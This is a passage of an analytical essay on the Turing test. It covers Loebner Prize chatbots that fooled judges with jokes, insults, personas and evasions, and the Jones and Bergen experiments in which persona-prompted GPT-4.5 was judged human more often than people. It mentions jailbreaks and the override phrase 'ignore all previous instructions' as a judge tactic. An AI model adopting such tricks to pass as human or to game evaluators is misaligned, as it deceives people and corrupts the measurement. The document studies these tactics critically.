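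The University of Rochester course notes *Meaning, Significance and Methods of Natural Language Processing (NLP)* explain why jokes are so good at convincing people without technical training that a chatbot is human. The public thinks of computers as literal-minded and logical, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, and can't imagine one producing something frivolous. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2008 Loebner Prize, made a similar point to Lafsky, saying, "People assume if there's any sign of humor, it can't be a machine."

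In one exchange Lafsky reports from that contest, a judge typed "Hello", and the program Ultra Hal replied that it was 8-something in the morning, so maybe the judge "ate something", and asked whether the judge got it. The judge typed "Yes". According to Lafsky, the pun helped convince the judge that Ultra Hal was human. A program needs only a clock and one stored sentence to make this reply, which fits almost any greeting between eight and nine in the morning.

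Elbot, which won that year, joked about being a robot. When a judge asked whether it understood the point of a Turing test, it replied, "There are some people who would not pass the Turing test themselves." Another judge asked about Warwick's enthusiasm for machines taking over the world, and Elbot said the world needed fixing up first. A judge who expects a program to hide what it is may well read a robot joke as irony from a human, and confederates do tease judges in this way.

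Some builders recommended humour for a different reason, to distract the judge from evaluating the conversation. When a judge asked Elbot how it was, for example, it described a dream about a robot performance of *The Barber of Seville* that collapsed because none of the robots had hair. The judge asked whether it thought that was funny, and Elbot answered that it had been more of a tragic nightmare. The judge had used two questions in a five-minute conversation and learned only that the partner had jokes, which the builder could have written long before.

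Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, but the other nine recognised it as a program despite its jokes. The result also doesn't show how much Elbot's humour helped compared with the rest of the program, which came from a company that made customer-service chatbots. Still, the evidence for jokes is stronger than for most tactics, because the organiser, the transcripts and at least one mistaken verdict all suggest that they helped.

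As a remedy, the Rochester notes propose that judges ask whether a partner can hold a serious, cooperative conversation, and disqualify any that persists in "jocular blather" or in pursuing its own topics. This would have hurt PC Therapist and Elbot badly. It might also have disqualified some people, such as the baseball fan ranked third most human in 1993, who answered the judge's questions with banter and declared that girls don't play real baseball.

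### Rudeness

People tend to read a program's failures as bad manners if they think a person is typing. Seibel repeats a story about a computer company's vice-president who was connected to ELIZA without knowing it. He thought an employee was being insolent and threatened to fire him. ELIZA had only turned his questions back on him, and its script contained no insults.

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, then a student at University College Dublin, wrote a deliberately rude version of ELIZA. It swore, doubted whatever the user told it and asked about their sex life. If someone typed "OK", it denied that anything was OK. It also had a few friendly lines, so it seemed to switch between friendly and hostile. Humphrys called it MGonz, and in February 1989 he set it to answer messages sent to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008)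 describes what happened next.

On 2 May 1989 a stranger at Drake University in Iowa exchanged messages with the program for an hour and a half, growing more and more furious. It kept repeating lines such as "ah type something interesting or shut up". He noticed the repetition, asked whether two people were sharing the account, and decided that Humphrys must have his silly sayings stored on special keys. He even typed that his opponent sounded like a robot that repeats everything, but he went on arguing. He also changed his answer about when he had last had sex after the program disputed it.

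The program had no memory. It had brought up sex only because the word "there", in a question about something else, matched an entry on a list of sexual words. The stranger then kept returning to the subject, and each boast or denial gave the program another word to match.

Insults suit a simple program. A program without memory can respond only to the last remark, and people who are quarrelling often do the same. Insults also give the program a plausible excuse for not answering questions, since an angry person may refuse to answer. And they make the other person defend themselves instead of testing their partner.

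The MGonz conversation shows how far someone will go to find a human explanation once they have assumed a human is there, but it isn't evidence about contests. The stranger had written to a person's account with no warning that a program might reply, and Humphrys calls this surprise crucial. Several other people who reached the program left after a line or two.

The best-known case from the Loebner Prize is that of Charles Platt, a writer who served as a human confederate in 1994. He reported in Wired that the judges had ranked him the most human of all, and he attributed this to having been moody, irritable and obnoxious. Nobody tested whether he would have ranked lower if he had been polite, but his explanation fits the idea that judges expected machines to be polite.

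In the 1993 contest, eight judges from the media each talked twice with eight partners, five humans and three programs. Weintraub's program, whose topic was "liberal or conservative", first agreed with the judge, then turned on him, calling liberals wimpy and saying they "make me want to torture small warm furry creatures". It added that most wealthy conservatives had to use laxatives. The judge told it that one of its lines was trite and that it hadn't answered the question.

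Weintraub's program won. A program that played a marriage counsellor came second among the programs, and Mauldin's, which played a friendly cat lover, came last. One judge ranked Weintraub's program above a human who had talked about martial arts, and another human, who had talked about abortion, also ranked below it once.

The three programs had different builders and topics, so comparing them can't establish why their results differed. Weintraub may also have won as much through jokes as through insults, because most of the insults were jokes.

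The 1995 results suggest that rudeness alone was not enough to win. In the transcript that Hutchens prints, Whalen's program, playing a night cleaner, told a judge "You're no better than the rest of them" and then swore. The outburst fitted the character, but the program had no answer when the judge objected, and it lost to PC Therapist.

### Attachment to programs

Weizenbaum found that people quickly became emotionally involved with ELIZA. His secretary, who knew it was a program, asked to be left alone with it. Some practising psychiatrists thought it could grow into an almost fully automatic form of therapy. Hutchens lists both reactions among the things that shocked Weizenbaum most.

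ELIZA keeps asking about the user without praising them, and it never gets bored or changes the subject to itself. People who confided in it were responding to something that looked like attention. They could confide in it without mistaking it for a human, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

Julia had the same effect on people who knew exactly what it was. Linda Julien, the programmer who introduced Foner to Julia, told him she really missed it when it was offline for months. Foner was struck that she spoke of it as people speak of a friend or a pet.

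Barry's case is different because he wanted Julia to be a woman. He complimented its name, asked for a description and proposed a private room. Very little in the replies encouraged him. Julia told him it would rather be "overhauled by a Yugo mechanic", said it didn't understand, or talked about hockey. It twice said "I live for your approval", which reads more like sarcasm than devotion. When he asked whether it was real or a recording, it replied, "I'm as real as you are, barry."

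Mauldin hadn't adjusted the program to respond better to Barry's advances. Julia gave everyone the same stock replies, and Barry read a remark about wanting a child as an invitation. Foner remarks that it isn't clear whether Julia passed a Turing test or Barry failed one. Barry did ask whether Julia was synthetic, and he later typed that he gave up and that it was fake.

Before Lara worked out that Julia was a program, she felt compassion for it and wondered whether it had a disability such as Down's syndrome. Afterwards she quizzed it on many subjects to prove to herself that she was superior to a machine. She told Foner that she wouldn't try to become a program's real friend, because it couldn't become attached to her.

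### Whether flattery won contests

A judge's feelings about a program could conflict with the verdict, as the writer Tracy Quan described in *Machine Language* (Salon, 1997). She had been the hidden human in the 1996 Loebner contest and was a judge the following year. One of the 1997 entrants, Robby Garner's program Barry Defacto, told her that she could "definitely consider a long-term conversation" with it, in the middle of a sentence that otherwise made little sense. She took this as veiled desire. It then asked what was so odd about coming to like a program, and she writes that her heart began to melt.

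Yet she found Catherine the most convincing program, and thought it had "the human ability to embarrass me". Catherine won the contest. Its character was a 26-year-old sub-editor on an astrology magazine who liked to talk about current events and was rather preoccupied with sex. Quan liked one program but found another more convincing, which is evidence against treating a judge's affection as a route to the prize.

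In a winning transcript from 1995, PC Therapist opened by telling the judge "i think you're cute" and suggesting that they get together later. The judge called it a sexist pig and said it should be judging her by her brains. The program typed the word "sex" eight times, said it had got that out of its system, and asked why she needed to tell it so. A few lines later the judge asked who Muddy Waters was and got advice about drinking water. PC Therapist won, but nothing in this exchange suggests that the compliment helped.

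The 1993 transcripts also show no sign that agreeing with the judge helped. Mauldin's program, which came last, repeatedly claimed to share the judge's interests. When the judge mentioned cats, it exclaimed at the coincidence and said it had two. When the judge said he liked bees, it replied "Me too."

The human whom five of the eight judges took for a program was also very agreeable. This confederate's topic was abortion, and Education Week's excerpt shows them claiming to be pro-life in one answer and pro-choice in another. The excerpt combines two judges' conversations, so some of the contradictions may come from the editing. Asked about exceptions to save the mother's life, the confederate typed, "Yes, I would agree with you on that." One answer repeated the judge's misspelling "abirtion", as an echoing program would. The confederate also admitted to deceiving a judge for the sake of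 a good argument, which is unusual for an agreeable person.

Builders and organisers rarely credited flattery for a program's success either. Whalen and Epstein attributed PC Therapist's wins to other things, such as its non sequiturs and its typing. Warwick talked about jokes and control of the conversation, telling Lafsky that the best machines seem to direct it, while weaker ones wait for questions and give short answers. Eugene Goostman took the lead in 2008 by asking judges about their jobs, sometimes twice. Such questions mainly keep the judge from asking the next one, though they may also please the judge.

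Agreement is also weak evidence that a chat partner is human, because any program can say "me too". A judge who expects computers to be obliging will count agreement against the partner. A rater choosing the better of two answers has no such reason to penalize agreement, which matters for sycophancy in trained models.

The strongest result for mirroring comes from the BotPrize, a contest without conversation in which players of the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004* decided during play which of their opponents were human. Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot, one of the two winners in 2012, copied the movements of a nearby player who didn't seem hostile. Players judged it human about 52 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 40 per cent for the human players.

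Copying may have pleased people, but it also showed them that their opponent had noticed what they were doing, which ordinary game programs seldom do. The other winner, from the University of Texas at Austin, scored almost the same using other methods, including replaying recorded human movements when it got stuck.

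## How entrants studied the judges, and what changed when the judges changed

The Loebner Prize made transcripts of its conversations available, so builders could read how earlier judges had reacted to each tactic. In every contest, a panel of judges ranked several programs that talked in different ways, and the next year's builders could keep what had worked. The contests operated like a slow optimization process, though nobody designed them as one.

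### HeX

Jason Hutchens, a programmer from Perth in Western Australia, wrote HeX for the 1996 contest. He allowed himself one month, from 1 to 29 February, for everything from analysis to debugging. His main rivals were Joseph Weintraub, who had spent five years on PC Therapist, and Robby Garner, who had been writing programs of this kind for fifteen. Hutchens set the deadline to argue that if a month's work could beat theirs, something was wrong with the contest.

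Hutchens started by collecting the transcripts of all the previous contests. He refused to read any books on the subject until the month was over, but he did read accounts by two people who had taken part. Thomas Whalen, explaining his defeat in 1995, warned that judges say things no one would ordinarily say to a stranger. Charles Platt wrote an article about being ranked the most human confederate after being rude to the judges. Hutchens concluded that his program needed emotions, and he modelled its character on himself so that its replies would be consistent.

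The transcripts gave him several more rules:

- Programs gave themselves away most often by repeating themselves word for word.
- Long replies seemed more human than curt ones.
- Judges often typed several sentences at once, and each sentence was usually about one topic, so a program could deal with them one by one.
- Judges nearly always ended a question with a question mark. Most questions started with a word such as "what" or "why", and most of the others with one of just twenty verbs.

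HeX could easily automate evasion by copying the phrase after the question word into a ready-made reply, so that "What is a glooble?" produced "I don't know what a glooble is". According to Whalen, judges disliked "I don't know", but this version repeated the judge's own word, which made it look as if someone had read the question.

Hutchens gives no counts for his first two rules, so they are a careful reader's impressions. The rule about repetition has other support, because judges in 1991 complained about repetition and users of Michael Mauldin's chatbot Julia noticed it too. The rule about length has less support, but it was very easy to follow, because a builder can make every reply longer without making any of them more sensible.

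HeX tried the following steps in order until one of them produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords in the judge's sentence and searched a database of stored replies for a match that it had not yet used.
2. It checked for common ways of tricking a program, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It generated a new sentence with a module called MegaHAL, and used it only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
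4. It rearranged the judge's sentence and returned it as a non sequitur, using one of hundreds of templates.
5. It accused the judge of being ungrammatical, or something of the kind.
6. If it had used up all those lines as well, it ran MegaHAL again and sent whatever came out.

HeX also had jokes for when a judge typed nothing, and after a successful reply it sometimes raised a new subject that it had prepared answers for.

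MegaHAL built sentences one word at a time, choosing each word from those that had followed the previous two words in its training text. Hutchens also entered it in the contest on its own. He trained that version on the transcripts of earlier contests and fully expected it to come last.

The order of the steps matters because only the first depends on a person having anticipated the judge's question. The second is there only to handle judges, since ordinary users rarely ask a chat partner to do sums. By the fifth step the program has failed completely, and it gives a reply that blames the judge.

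In Hutchens's sample conversation, a user tells HeX that he is feeling great, and it replies, "If you are feeling great, it's your business, mate!" When he objects that this isn't very nice, HeX agrees and asks who cares. The first reply looks like a template that didn't quite fit, but it passes as cheek from this character. HeX also complains about the freezing temperatures, a line evidently meant for a contest in New York. When the user says it isn't that cold, HeX talks about the nice weather back home.

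Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996) reported that HeX did better than any other program in the 1996 contest. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, uses the win as an argument against the contest, much as Hutchens had intended. His paper refers to the contest as a future event, so he had said what a win would mean before he knew the result.

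The month is a little misleading, because other people had already done much of the trial and error. Hutchens had the transcripts of five contests and the advice of a defeated rival. This makes the result more relevant to training on ratings, where each round also starts from a record of what earlier raters preferred. In 1997 he entered SEPO, a program he considered much more powerful than HeX, and it came second. Its rivals were different, so the two results don't prove that the extra power was useless.

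### Programs that learned from the public

A contest produced only a few dozen conversations with programs each year. Builders who put their programs online could collect far more, but from people who mostly had no reason to try to tell whether they were talking to a program or a person.

Mauldin had been developing Julia and its sister programs since November 1989, and Julia had been talking to players of online games since January 1990. Foner's *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* reprints a message in which Mauldin remarks that a program with a female name gets a lot of attention from lonely male adolescents. Julia had answers for such attention. When a player named Barry asked whether it was a virgin, it replied that as far as he was concerned it always would be.

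Loebner judges rarely needed that answer. They were more likely to ask a plain question and catch Julia answering truthfully, so Mauldin added the "contest mode" that lied about Julia's age. Julia had spent almost four years among the public but still came last of the three programs in December 1993. The players had helped Mauldin make Julia good at living in a game, which was a different task from convincing contest judges.

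Richard Wallace drew much more on the public for A.L.I.C.E. His *History of Alice* describes a program with the same basic design as ELIZA, but with about 41,000 stored pairs of patterns and replies where ELIZA had about 200. More importantly, Wallace put the program on the web and wrote replies to what visitors had typed, so he didn't have to guess what people would say.

This was practical because people are predictable. About 2,000 words accounted for 95 per cent of the first words visitors typed, and on average only about two different words followed each of these. A few remarks came up very often and a huge number came up rarely, so Wallace wrote replies to the most common ones first.

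Software then helped Wallace find the gaps. Many of A.L.I.C.E.'s patterns ended in a wildcard, which matches any words. If visitors kept asking who Socrates was and the program matched only "who is" plus a wildcard, the software suggested "who is Socrates" as a new pattern. A person, called the botmaster, wrote the reply or rejected the suggestion. Wallace called this process "Targeting".

He kept a person in charge because he didn't trust the public to teach the program. Many visitors deliberately fed it false information. Hutchens had put a version of MegaHAL on the web without such an editor, and it learned from whatever people typed. After many thousands of visitors, it could produce sentences in about six languages.

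Wallace also ran an early experiment on what keeps people talking. A.L.I.C.E. opened conversations with one of about 40 lines chosen at random, and he compared the average length of the conversations that followed. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations and "What do you think caused World War I?" to the shortest. He later lost the data, so the size of the difference is unknown. By staying or leaving, visitors in effect voted on what the program should say, though none had agreed to act as a judge.

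A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize in 2000 and 2001. In the 2001 contest, ten judges each spent about 15 minutes with each of eight programs and two people. One judge ranked A.L.I.C.E. above one of the people. Wallace acknowledged that judges trying to expose programs talk more aggressively than ordinary visitors. Preparing replies to thousands of common remarks still seems to have helped, since even a suspicious judge has to say hello and will probably ask some of the usual questions.

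Jabberwacky, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, stored what people typed to it and reused their lines as replies when a similar remark came up. Versions of it won the prize in 2005 and 2006. The wording was natural because people had written it, but the replies came from thousands of people with different lives. A judge who compared the program's answers about its job or family could find contradictions that no single person would produce.

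Publishing the test questions had a more direct effect on builders. In Chip Vivant's *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, the builder describes keeping a notebook of things the program ought to be able to do. When the organisers announced a deadline of 30 May, only five months away, the builder called the list "delusional" and used the contest's screening questions to decide what to cut. The first set of questions was about time, and the organisers had promised that the computer's clock would be right to within a minute or two. Telling the time is at least a real ability, so studying for this test did less harm than studying a judge's weaknesses.

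### Protecting the programs from the judges

The committee that designed the 1991 contest knew that a skilled questioner would defeat the programs. In the collection by Epstein and colleagues, Robert Epstein writes that the members took great pains to protect the programs, and that the computer scientist Allen Newell was especially insistent on this. The committee expected open conversation to be a disaster for the programs, perhaps for decades, and considered holding an open test about every five years.

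The members argued over whether judges could be aggressive and whether computer science graduate students could serve. They chose bright people who knew little or nothing about computing and forbade them to use "trickery or guile". They limited the topics for the same reason, but no one could say exactly what a topic included. The evening before the contest, they were still debating whether a judge whose topic was clothing could ask what Michael Jordan wears, since the question might be a sneaky way to find out whether the partner knew about basketball.

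Shieber gives examples of how hard the rule on trickery was to apply. Asking whether there are any dogs in Washington seemed odd, but asking whether there are many sounded better. Asking about marmosets in Washington was odd too, unless the judge meant the zoo. One referee would have ruled out even the zoo question because it was not strictly about the city.

The rule also excluded both tests that Weintraub later suggested for exposing his own program, gibberish and repeated questions. The referees had discussed the gibberish test the night before the contest, when they met the committee to agree on what the rule meant. Dennett, who headed the committee, had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions often leads to a "drastic overestimation" of what programs can do.

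The open contest of 1995 removed these protections, and the programs did considerably worse. Its judges were mostly journalists, and all of them worked in or around the computer industry.

A transcript in Hutchens's paper shows how open questioning could expose a program. The judge asked Garner's entrant, FRED, whether it liked the band Nine Inch Nails, and FRED replied that it didn't want to discuss religion. Later it claimed that *Star Trek* had almost everything. The judge asked whether this included Nine Inch Nails, and FRED said yes, but when asked which episode, it said it couldn't remember. The judge then asked which *Star Trek* series it was, and FRED answered, "No, he was a pirate." A distracted fan might have given any one of these answers, but the judge kept asking about the same claim until FRED's replies stopped making sense.

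Even then, the judge didn't simply conclude that FRED was a program. A few lines later, the judge complained that if FRED was human, it was supposed to be trying to sound human. Judges who know about computers also know people who like to joke about them. Another judge in the same contest apparently suspected an acquaintance of playing the fool, and told PC Therapist, "Daniel, I know it is you".

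The 1995 result can't separate the effects of expertise and freedom, because both changed at once and the topic limits disappeared too. The transcripts suggest that freedom mattered a great deal. A judge could ask FRED which episode without knowing how the program worked, but a judge in 1991 might have wondered whether the question was on topic. Expertise probably helped judges decide what to try and how to interpret the answer. Shieber notes that computer experts could easily pick out the programs in 1991, when many of the replies used tricks familiar from ELIZA.

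Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, infers from a 1948 report that Turing expected experts to explain away any success. Turing wrote there that whether we see something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One man might find a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not. Turing's worry about experts is reasonable for a machine that can think, but knowing PC Therapist's rules led a judge to the right answer.

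### How long the judges had

Time limits also protected the programs. Hutchens mentions a builder whose program typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions per session. PC Therapist was faster, but in Shieber's excerpts from 1991 its replies took an average of 75 seconds. At that pace, a seven-minute conversation allows only five replies, even if the judge types instantly.

Short conversations also hide repetition, the fault that Hutchens thought gave programs away most. Suppose a program picks at random from 20 stock lines whenever it is stuck. If it gets stuck five times, the chance that it repeats a line is about 42 per cent. If it gets stuck 15 times, a repeat is practically certain. HeX avoided this by keeping track of the lines it had used, but a long conversation could exhaust its supply and leave it with only MegaHAL's babble.

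The organisers gave judges five minutes per partner in 2003, at least 20 minutes per pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes again in 2008 and 2009, and 25 from 2010, according to a passage quoted in an otherwise unrelated forum thread, *U.S.Air Force Affiliated Researchers Want To Let AI Launch Nukes*. Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges in 2008. In 2010, when judges had five times as long, only one program fooled any of them.

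That program was Suzette, and in Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), its builder gives much of the credit to its human opponent. Suzette was tied with Carpenter's Cleverbot until the third round, when the judge's human partner was confusing and vague. The judge chose an irritated, bored Suzette as the person instead, and that one vote won it the contest.

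The drop between 2008 and 2010 is only weak evidence that time helps judges, because the programs and judges were also different. The Suzette result better illustrates how noisy the contest was as a guide for builders. Anyone who looked to that year's winner for ideas would have been studying a program that won because of somebody else's bad answers.

### Shieber's springs

Shieber didn't think better rules would fix the contest, and he argued this by comparing it with a prize that had worked. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. A team led by Paul MacCready won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*.

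Shieber gives two reasons for this success. The prize had a clear purpose, to draw people into a field where nobody was working. The task was also only just beyond existing technology, because engineers already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the human body well enough. He contrasts it with a prize, never won, that the Paris newspaper *La Justice* offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a flight one metre long and ten centimetres high could win an award.

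In his view, Turing's full test was as far out of reach in 1991 as Versailles had been. The committee restricted the conversation to bring the test closer, but this only let entrants win without the ability the test was meant to detect.

Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's day, with an annual contest that always has a winner. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. No one can invent the wing in the year before the next contest, so everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight. Epstein had said much the same about conversation programs after the 1991 contest. Shieber added in a postscript that "bigger springs had prevailed" when Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy.

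Shieber describes the same problem among professional research groups, which competed on carefully designed language tasks at the Message Understanding Conferences. Over several conferences the entrants moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and filling in templates, because these suited the restricted tasks. This is probably his best evidence, since the tests had objective scoring and no lay judges to fool.

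Salon (2003) draws a similar comparison with a prize for a tiny working motor. The prize was meant to encourage new technology, but an engineer won it with conventional techniques and very small parts. He got the money because he had met the terms, and Shieber thought Weintraub deserved his win for the same reason.

Shieber proposed replacing the contest with an occasional award, given by a committee of eminent researchers, for discoveries that might one day contribute to Turing's goal. Candidates would then have an incentive to impress the committee rather than to fool lay judges.

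In a published reply, Loebner argued that holding the contest every year gave people time to pursue long-term ideas, because there would always be another prize to aim for. He said that entrants competed with one another and didn't have to match anybody's idea of a perfect program, and that a weak winner would encourage others to enter. He also defended the idea of trying to fly with springs. If people had tried it early on, he suggested, they might have understood stress and strain sooner and built more comfortable coaches than the mail coach to Vienna that Mozart complained had hurt his backside in 1781.

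The point about springs is fair, because research often proves useful in unexpected ways. His answer on timing is weaker. A builder could spend ten years on a new approach and enter only at the end, but the prize would go to someone else's tricks every year until then. The later history also supports Shieber. The language models that eventually did well in Turing's test came from research outside the contest, and PC Therapist and HeX contributed nothing obvious to them.

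Loebner also wanted to develop the Turing test by running it, and he had more success with that goal. Dennett told Shieber that the contest would teach them little about AI for a long time, but perhaps something about social psychology. Shieber objected that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. He was right, which is why it is hard to tell which of PC Therapist's habits won it votes. But the transcripts record in more detail than the scores how people judge a hidden partner.

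Relations between Loebner and the researchers got worse. Salon reports that Dennett resigned as chair after Loebner rejected a proposed revision of the rules. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop the contest. Loebner declared Minsky a co-sponsor, reasoning that the contest would end when a program won the grand prize and Minsky would then owe the winner $100.

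### Machines built to pass

Gonçalves argues that critics have blamed Turing for contests he would have rejected. In his reading, a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody built it specifically to pass it. Otherwise, he writes, the judges are like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment. This condition would have disqualified HeX and probably nearly every other Loebner Prize winner.

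He relies on two passages from Turing. In 1950 Turing wrote that a machine prepared by teaching would probably acquire human fallibility naturally, without special "coaching". In a lecture the following year, Turing warned against arranging a machine's experiences so that they automatically produced a structure its makers had planned. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

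These passages don't quite establish a rule. The first describes "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game", so Turing evidently had no objection to preparation as such. In the same paper, the machine makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he was happy to allow it spelling mistakes and pauses. The lecture is about what counts as genuine learning and doesn't set entry conditions for a contest.

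The condition is a good one whether or not Turing held it. If a program handles a strange question well and its builder didn't anticipate anything like it, the answer is evidence of a general ability. HeX's witty answer to a sum was evidence only that Hutchens had read the transcripts and knew judges would ask for sums.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback would fail this condition if developers used the same kind of verdict both to train a model and to measure it. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained their models on raters' preferences and then reported how often raters preferred the results. They also counted how often the models made things up, which was a better check because the training didn't directly reward a low count.

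## Language models in the same test

The Loebner builders used personas, non sequiturs and typing errors to cover for programs that couldn't follow a conversation. Modern language models usually can follow one, but a persona still helped GPT-4.5. It beat real people at seeming human when its instructions gave it a character to play, and lost to them without one.

### The experiments with GPT-4.5

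Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the final results of their 2025 study and add a longer test. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge typed to this person and a program at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A typical conversation had eight messages.

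Over 1,023 games, judges chose the program as the human this often:

| Program | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

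A score near 50 per cent could mean that a program is hard to tell from a person or that the judges are guessing at random. The test included ELIZA to help distinguish between these explanations. Random guessing would have given ELIZA about half its games, but it won fewer than a quarter.

The students did better than the online workers against every program. They could ask a fellow student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, which may have helped. They still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real student in more than two thirds of games.

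Short conversations had helped the early contest programs avoid detection, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and no option to finish early. In this version, 205 online workers played 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMa, the only language model in both tests, scored nine points lower among online workers than it had in the first. That drop is small enough to be chance, so the extra ten minutes helped the judges a little at most.

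Judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were not consistently more accurate. In the 1990s computer experts could quickly recognise ELIZA's tricks, but Jones and Bergen didn't recruit experts, so their result is weak evidence of how well experts would do now.

### What was in the persona prompt

All the language models received written instructions, called a prompt. The plain version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also explained the game and the screen, and supplied recent news and some facts the human players would know, such as their pay. The persona version added a character, a subdued, introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture. They write short replies in slang, leave out full stops and don't know very much.

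Most of this would have been familiar to someone who built chatbots for the Loebner Prize. The character's age and ignorance excuse poor answers, as Eugene Goostman's did, and his introversion excuses dull ones. The missing full stops serve the same purpose as PC Therapist's typing errors. The short replies are new. Jason Hutchens had concluded from the transcripts of the early 1990s that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. Judges in 2025 had probably used chatbots that answer a casual question with several tidy paragraphs, so a curt reply looked human to them.

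The models also waited before sending each message. The delay grew with the number of characters in the message they had received and in their reply, roughly as a person's reading and typing time would.

Jones and Bergen tested the same models with and without a persona, a comparison that is missing for Eugene Goostman. The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's score and 18 to LLaMa's. GPT-4.5's odds of being picked rose nearly fivefold, from about 0.55:1 to 2.7:1. But they tested the persona only as a whole, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from its slang, brevity, punctuation or ignorance.

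They had also chosen this persona because it worked in a preliminary study, where they tried five prompts on seven models and kept the best combinations. An earlier prompt was refined even more. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe revising it in response to transcripts and verdicts from a preliminary study, in which the best version had played 855 games. The Loebner builders worked the same way between contests, but with far less data and longer waits.

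In the 2024 test, GPT-4 was prompted to act as a young person who made spelling mistakes, didn't take the game seriously and was weak on maths and languages. Each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of cases, real people in 67 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. A common reason for calling a partner a machine was that it seemed to be forcing a persona or was too informal.

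### How the judges decided

Judges in the five-minute games mostly chatted. They made small talk about the partner's day or job in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, though Turing's examples included arithmetic and chess. In 19 per cent they asked whether the partner was human.

The judges who did best said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all previous ones. Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish for exposing his own program in 1991. Few judges tried either method, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so the figures can't show that the methods caused their success.

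Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. In the 2024 experiment, 75 per cent of games with questions about human experiences had ended in a correct verdict, well above average. The two experiments used different models and formats, but the change is what one would expect if newer models had got better at describing experiences such as being in love, of which their training data contains many descriptions.

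When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many could only report a feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when judges gave other reasons, such as how a partner handled questions. One judge complained that a partner "always asks question back", which was ELIZA's basic technique and now helped judges spot a machine.

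Judges were also often right when they picked a partner as the human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know". The judge who thought Cynthia Clay knew too much to be human was wrong in 1991, but language models have made that suspicion reasonable. This also explains why the persona prompt described someone who knew little.

ELIZA's wins show that a judge's verdict depends heavily on what the judge expects from AI. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was unlike the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." ELIZA's manner hadn't changed since the 1960s, but by 2025 people associated AI with eager helpfulness. GPT-4o with the plain prompt did no better than ELIZA, even though it understood the questions.

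### Whether the models won by cheap tricks

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that models won the games through slang and missing punctuation. They accept that judges paid a lot of attention to style, but reply that a three-party test compares the model directly with a person, so it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. They think a model could fail because of superficial mistakes but would need more than superficial tricks to succeed.

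The experiment doesn't quite test this, because it doesn't include a program with the persona but without the conversational ability, such as ELIZA rewritten as a bored teenager. It does include GPT-4.5 without the persona, which did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The closest example of the missing case is Eugene Goostman, which convinced a third of its judges in 2014, when they had different expectations of machines. That suggests tricks alone would fall short of 50 per cent, so Jones and Bergen are probably right. But once a program can hold a conversation about as well as the person it is compared with, small differences in manner can decide the verdict, and comparing the two directly doesn't prevent that.

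The human partners were also at a disadvantage because of their instructions. The model was given a character that its designers had picked for its success with judges, while the people had no character to play. A bad answer from one confederate can also let a program win, as happened with Suzette in 2010. That kind of luck should even out over 254 games, but the difference in instructions does not. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but nobody has tried it.

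*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the test's own logic, a machine's best possible score is 50 per cent, since judges would choose a perfect imitation as often as the original. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so a judge who knew about its advantage could have reversed every verdict and been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat others in the test. They conclude that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI.

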